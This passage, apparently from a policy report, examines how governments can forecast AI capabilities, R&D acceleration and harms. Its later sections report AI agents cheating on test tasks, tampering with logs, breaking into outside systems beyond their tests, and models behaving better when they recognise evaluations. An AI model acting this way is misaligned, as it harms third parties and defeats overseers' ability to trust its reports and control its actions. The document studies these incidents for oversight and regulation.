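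The method is also awkward to use for dangerous abilities. To forecast whether models will be able to help make a pathogen, someone would have to collect examples of that work, often a few hundred, and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills.

On a harder programming test, where the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems, they predicted that the ability would appear in a model with around 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model of the same kind to test the prediction on.

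Newer methods try to get more information from weak models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test shows zero, but this kind of method can detect the rare success and track the rate as models grow. It suits problems where a computer can check thousands of answers, which rules out most laboratory work. Another method, rBridge, uses a frontier model's written reasoning to decide which parts of a small model's answer matter most. It is harder to see how that could work for an ability that no frontier model has yet.

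*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest scores that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, because models with similar pre-training compute can score very differently after post-training. A regulator worried about misuse cares more about that upper limit than about a typical model's score.

### Cyberattacks and unfamiliar games

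Two cases from the past year show how these difficulties affect abilities that people were already watching.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures their time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The February figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't say whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

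After a year, models would be able to do tasks 2.8 times as long at the November rate and 5.9 times as long at the February rate. The forecast for a year ahead doubled within three months, and even the new one was soon too low. A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both groups anticipated the ability and noticed it speeding up, but a government that had planned around AISI's first estimate would have acted too late.

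With ARC-AGI-3 there was no trend to extend at all. This test puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier models had these official scores in 2026:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

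In March, a score of 0.5% was compatible with almost any later score. In hindsight, the rise was fairly regular. If the score is treated as a probability of success, the odds roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. But three points from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and only the first was available in March. Although the smooth curve fits the mirage argument, it became visible only once it was too late to plan around.

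ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under different set-ups. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games. The 99.9% comes from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The adapter affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With the adapter on and reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

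Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already shown a similar effect. It scored 7.8% on the standard harness, from which a regulator would have concluded that it could barely do the task. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that two changes of the same kind tripled the model's scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, though nobody seems to have verified this. When an ability appears therefore depends partly on who sets up the test and how hard they try.

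### The unexpected capabilities problem

Abilities are hard to foresee, which is the basis of a well-known argument for testing models before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem". Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

They start from the pattern that Ganguli and colleagues described, in which average performance improves smoothly but particular abilities appear suddenly. They acknowledge that researchers dispute the suddenness, and the mirage argument does weaken that claim. But the case for testing doesn't depend on suddenness, because an ability that grows gradually will surprise the developer just as much if nobody measures it.

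Their next premise is that a general-purpose model could do so many different things that nobody can test for all of them. This is hard to deny, and it would be true even if every ability followed a perfectly predictable curve.

Anderljung and colleagues also argued in 2023 that people can make a model more capable after its release. Customers can fine-tune it, tell it to reason step by step, or connect it to tools such as a search engine. Their examples were fairly modest. The ARC-AGI-3 results are much stronger evidence, because changes to the software around the model turned a middling score into a nearly perfect one.

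Finally, like Ganguli and colleagues, they point out that users find abilities and faults that the developer missed. Years after GPT-3's release, for example, someone discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made the model malfunction.

Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation may fail to prevent severe risks unless it requires enough testing before release. Testing between training and release makes sense because a regulator has only a forecast before training, and forecasts of individual abilities are unreliable. Once the model is trained, evaluators can measure its abilities directly, and the company can still fairly easily add safeguards or withhold the model if the results are bad.

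However, if nobody can test for everything and people will improve the model after release, a good test result before release doesn't prove that the model is safe. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), explains that tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly show that it lacks one. Its example is a model that tells no lies in 100 tests. A model that lies 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100, and it might lie much more often in situations that the tests don't cover. CFG concludes that governments should also use measures that don't depend on tests, such as liability and controls on hardware.

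Anderljung and colleagues accept part of this, and want developers to monitor released models and repeat their risk assessments when they learn something important. They also suggest that developers avoid large jumps in ability between generations. The fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues suggest roughly how small those jumps would need to be. If each new model used less than twice the compute of the last, even their shortest-range forecast would extend to the next model. Developers could get much the same benefit by pausing to test a large model partway through training. Neither approach would catch an ability that comes from post-training or a new harness, so evaluators would have to test again after those changes.

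### A list without dates

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out extremely damaging cyberattacks, and evading human control. Three years later the list is still useful. AISI tracks cyber ability closely, and companies added safeguards in 2025 because of the biological risk. Governments could have started funding tests of all four abilities as soon as they read the paper.

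The list contains no prediction of which ability will arrive first, or in what year, and the forecasting experiments give little reason to think that anyone could have made a reliable one. The list may also be incomplete, so a government should keep some of its evaluators free to look for abilities that nobody has listed.

For each ability on the list, evaluators can break the task into stages and start scoring every stage now, while models still fail at the whole task. They should let models use the best tools and settings available, since attackers will do the same. Even if the law names a level of ability instead of a date, as companies' safety frameworks do, legislators can't safely wait for the warning before drafting it, because the warning gives 5 to 12 months' notice and the lead time is 18 months. The law has to be in force before the warning comes, so that the regulator only has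 to decide whether a model has reached that level.

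## Dates for advanced AI, and AI that speeds up AI research

Five to twelve months' notice of a new ability is too little time to pass most statutes, so a legislature may prefer to ask experts what year AI will reach some milestone. To plan around their answer, it has to assume that experts can date the milestone to within a year or two, and that the process behind past progress will continue at a similar rate. Experts have a poor record of dating milestones, mostly because they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The second assumption may already be wrong, because AI companies use AI for a growing part of their own research.

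### What forecasters expected

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on two tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by mid-2022, and the actual score was about 50%. They were closer on MMLU, a set of general knowledge exams, where they expected 57% and the actual score was 67.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers made better forecasts in the contest's second year. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other subjects, again underestimated the scores.

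The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, held a much larger contest between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and they answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both gave low probabilities to what then happened, and the superforecasters gave much lower ones:

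| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU by June 2025 | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) by June 2025 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 9% chance do sometimes happen, and these four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because better models raise all the scores together. But these forecasts erred in the same direction as those in Steinhardt's contest, which involved different people.

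FRI's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk shows how such an error could affect a government. Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, published test results suggesting that OpenAI's o3 already had.

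The same experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once a model reached that level. A health ministry that trusted their date would have scheduled its safeguards for the 2030s, although the condition for the higher risk was met within about two months of the survey. (The test is a written one, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can guide a novice through the work.)

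### A forecast that was too fast, then too slow

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, made the opposite error. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that most of the scenario's early qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that the quantities it could measure had moved at only about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

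They graded their own work, and averaging differently gave a result as high as 84%. Still, few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade.

The group's dates have moved a lot since then. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. He moved it partly because of new data from METR, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone required (at 80% success) from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded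 to the milestone, and they started to use revenue and the speed-up of programmers as well.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. AI Futures calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Its most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

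Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027, and employees' own estimates of their speed-up give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods draw heavily on data from one company. The group also said they had published quickly and could not yet explain why their old model failed.

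A statute with a lead time of 18 months would have been through two large revisions of this forecast before it took effect.

### Different milestones, different dates

Some of the spread between published dates comes from the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. When the question was about unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it was about machines being able to fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

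In November 2025, FRI launched a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median date was 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

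| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| FRI, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, as FRI defines it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
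| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The gap between FRI's panel and AI Futures is mostly a real disagreement about how AI will develop, and especially about whether AI will speed up its own development. The last milestone in the table is at least as demanding as FRI's, yet AI Futures expects it some twenty years earlier, so different definitions can't explain the gap. FRI surveyed its panel before METR's findings, which may account for a little of it.

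### The feedback loop

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If this yields a better model, that model is also better at research, so the next improvement comes sooner. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note from METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper on whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

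A simplified calculation shows what that takes. Measure progress by how much performance a developer gets from the same chips. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also gives the company better AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and multiplies the amount of research it does per month by m. Then

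time for the next doubling = (k/m) × time for the last doubling

Progress speeds up if m is greater than k, and slows down if it is smaller. When AI does all the research, m might be 2, since twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With m = 2 and a first doubling that takes a year:

| k | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 35 months |
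| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 2.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 69 months |

While people still do much of the work, m is lower. If a doubling adds only 30% to the company's research (m = 1.3), then even with k at 1.6 each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. AI can therefore greatly speed up research without setting off a runaway process.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gain. If a share s of the work becomes f times as fast and the rest stays the same,

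overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

If AI speeds up 60% of the work by a factor of 12, the work as a whole goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the whole would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's measurements show that AI helps more with some tasks than others. Working on their own, its agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

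Computing power is probably the most important bottleneck. Developing new training methods requires running experiments on chips, and doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of chips. How much this matters depends on whether good researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. People who expect a fast takeoff think they largely can.

### METR at Anthropic

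Until autumn 2026, nearly all the evidence about AI speeding up research came from the companies themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to check how much AI was speeding up research there. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time staff and that METR took no payment.

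METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the ECI depends on the method of analysis. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, according to Bot Mutiny, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

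METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration today, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR bases this guess on interviews, surveys and internal data that it says can be interpreted in several ways.

The finding is stronger evidence that research has sped up than that the speed-up will sustain itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes on its own, which suggests that m is still well below 2. METR saw signs that this will change soon, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times during the project.

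METR's estimate may be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate real progress. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and an average over the year would understate them.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable ground for keeping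 the details from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

### Twelve times, eight times or less than two

Anthropic's own measures look more dramatic than METR's conclusion, mainly because they measure smaller parts of the work.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |
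| Code merged per person per day at Anthropic, against 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Pace of model improvement at Anthropic, as METR estimates it | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Value of work with AI tools, in METR's own survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

The first figure comes from informal polls on Slack. METR treats them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good as the old. That is a big assumption, and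 others at METR disagree with the argument.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did that work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also has each new model try to make some training code run faster, another task that a computer can score automatically. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

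Surveys elsewhere give lower numbers. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from a 1.4-fold to a 2-fold increase, and METR suspected that even these were too high. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

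A 1.7-fold gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in overall progress than the 1.7-fold gain AI Futures inferred for Anthropic, because progress also depends on chips. If progress grows with the square root of labour times chips, 1.7 times the labour with the same chips gives only 1.3 times the progress. To get 1.7 times the progress from labour alone, a company would need almost three times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain in labour very unlikely when Anthropic first made its claims about Mythos. METR's findings make such a gain more plausible than it was then.

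The other doubts are about what caused the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic started behind its competitors, and that catching up is easier than leading. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview was simply a larger model, in which case progress would soon slow to its old rate. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this last explanation, but not the other two.

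The dates depend heavily on which explanation is chosen. If the acceleration is 1.4 times, as it is with all developers included, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI speeds up progress about 1.3 times, far below the 1.7 times that AI Futures used in its model. The 2027 dates are therefore based largely on one company's uncertain estimate, and most of the evidence for it is redacted.

AI's acceleration of AI research matters for planning even if it never becomes self-sustaining. If progress doubles in speed, policymakers writing a rule with an 18-month lead time have to anticipate as much progress as they previously would have for a rule with a 36-month lead time.

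### Planning with an unreliable date

A forecast date for advanced AI is a weak basis for a rule. The people who study the question full-time moved their forecasts by a year or more between August and November, and experts' errors have ranged from predicting advances somewhat too early to predicting them many years too late.

Naming a milestone in the law instead of a date helps only if someone can tell when AI reaches it. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of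 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so no one can say in which month a company passed 2.

METR (2026) had found a more basic fault in Anthropic's February report. The company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. A regulator that relies on such a threshold needs its own access to the data and should start acting somewhat below the threshold.

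An unreliable date can still justify preparation, because preparation depends on the chance of an early date and not on the most likely one. If p is the chance that the milestone arrives within the period, C the cost of preparing and D the damage that preparation would prevent, then preparing is worthwhile when

p × D > C

In a hypothetical example, a government could spend $50 million on a team to inspect automated AI research. The team would take two years to build and would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2028. The money is well spent if the chance of that arrival is above 5%. Lifland and colleagues put it far above that, and a sceptic who thinks it is 10% should make the same choice. Another measure might prevent the same damage but cost companies $300 million. That measure would need a chance of at least 30%, so the decision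 would depend much more on whose forecast is right.

Advanced AI could arrive well before the median forecast. When FRI launched its panel, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would look most like its "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A government can accept the panel's median of 2050 and still have good reason to start building that team now.

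The obvious objection to planning for early dates is that people have been predicting the imminent arrival of advanced AI for sixty years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. In May 2026 it was writing just over 80% of merged code at Anthropic, which is not a typical company. If a government prepares each time someone gives an early date, it will waste money and find it harder to get support when the danger is real.

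These failures are a good reason to give less weight to any particular early date. They don't reduce the chance of early arrival to a few percent, because the errors in forecasts scored since 2021 were mostly underestimates of progress, and people who expected slow progress made some of the largest ones. Simon also had no measured trend to extend, whereas today's forecasters have several, though they disagree about the slope. The objection is much stronger against measures that help only if the early date is right and impose burdens from the first day. If advanced AI arrives five years later than forecast, the main consequence for inspectors, secure access to company data and tests of automated research is that the government paid for them early.

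## How systems behave and what harm follows

A government that knows what an AI system can do must still work out what the system will do and how much damage will follow. Estimates of damage based on ability alone have been both too high and too low. Models that matched expert virologists on a written test did not measurably help beginners finish the equivalent laboratory work. In 2026, AI agents that their developers were only testing broke into outside organisations' computers.

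### From ability to harm

A model has an ability if it can do something when a skilled person asks and nothing prevents it. Its behaviour is what it does in use, which covers whether it complies with a request and whether it does the same thing unasked. Harm also requires an opportunity, a victim and defences that fail.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year ask a model to help them attack a hospital's network. The model helps 5% of them, 10% of those attackers find a hospital with a weakness they can use, and staff stop half of the resulting attacks. That leaves 2.5 successful attacks a year. If better training cuts the share of people the model helps to 0.5%, successful attacks fall to one every four years, even though the model is as capable as before.

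*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes how AI might contribute to extinction or permanent collapse, but gives no probability of extinction. It traces a system's effects to what the system can do, what it has permission to do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse, says that the model's ability sets the upper limit of the threat and that, below that limit, the critical variable is how readily the model complies with requests.

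Developers can change a model's willingness to help with harmful requests between releases, and anyone can change it in an open-weight model. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that retraining such a model to drop its refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most. He adds that about 15,000 models altered this way are available on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading AI models. Because the original model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how these copies behave, governments should plan around what an open-weight model can do rather than what it refuses to do.

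### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system performs or behaves in tests before release and in real use. It can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

Tests often overstate danger because the experts who write the questions can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, which beginners often can't do. Tests can also understate danger. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day, so a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen often after release. Users also find better tools and settings than the testers had, as with ARC-AGI-3.

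The most awkward cause is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.01% of tasks that it recognises as tests. Evaluators who run 10,000 such tests will see about one failure and underestimate the real rate by a factor of 100. Running another 100,000 will make them more confident in their estimate without making it more accurate.

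This is another reason why, as CFG argued, a good test result can't prove that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Few frontier models could satisfy a law that required proof that they are harmless.

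### Beginners in a laboratory

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's success at a task, compared with other available tools. The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks representing the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff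 who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the group without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

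After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. It is decent evidence that AI did not have a huge effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence that it had no effect.

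The help fell short partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten members of the AI group also never uploaded a photograph for the model to analyze. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

Specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey had expected much more, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The trial included OpenAI's o3, whose virology test score had surprised biosecurity experts. The experts surveyed underestimated that score but overestimated how much such models would help a beginner, so a health ministry that corrected only the first mistake would have overreacted.

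The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and the best models have improved a great deal since. People are also getting better at using them, and software built around a model can supply some of the skill that these beginners lacked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, the trial was easier than the real work in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

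The trial's results also came out almost six months after its last session, so even a regulator that ran such trials continuously would always be reading about slightly older models.

### Rare answers and large numbers

Developers can estimate the chance of a behaviour too rare to appear in a small test, provided they can define that behaviour exactly. A model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Because a language model assigns a probability to every token, researchers can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

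Nearly all the danger lies in the few worst queries. Let p(n) be the level of elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries roughly follow

−log p(n) = K / n^d

where K and d are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. In words, each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm shrinks by the same factor.

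Here is an invented example in which the logarithm halves each time. The developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| One query in | Chance that it produces the harmful answer | −log₁₀ of that chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | 0.5 | Forecast |

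If the testers had read one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A million queries from the public would almost certainly produce at least one if the pattern holds.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared the forecasts with results from the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, as its standing instructions varied. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from acting on it.

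Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for an event that nobody has seen yet, but poor for setting a legal limit. The forecast also depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst query in 1,000 had a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not the kind. Attackers adjust their wording to whatever works, and customers find new uses for a model. If the model also recognises tests, the measurements at the top of the table are wrong, and so are the forecasts extrapolated from them. Jones and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on live traffic after release, which would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could reasonably ask a large developer to do this, since it doesn't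 require predicting what the public will type.

### Agents that left the test

The incidents of 2026 involved behaviour that nobody had asked for. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title, describes about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

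Other developers' agents did similar things. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that UK researchers counted 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during permissive cyber tests that involved real outside systems. *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in July and blamed faults in the test environment. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) notes that, over the year, agents in training or testing also got into the reporting service for Australia's Medicare statistics and altered another organisation's database.

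The developers knew that these models could hack, since they were measuring that ability. They did not foresee that agents would use it on outsiders, and the weak separation between the tests and the internet made this possible.

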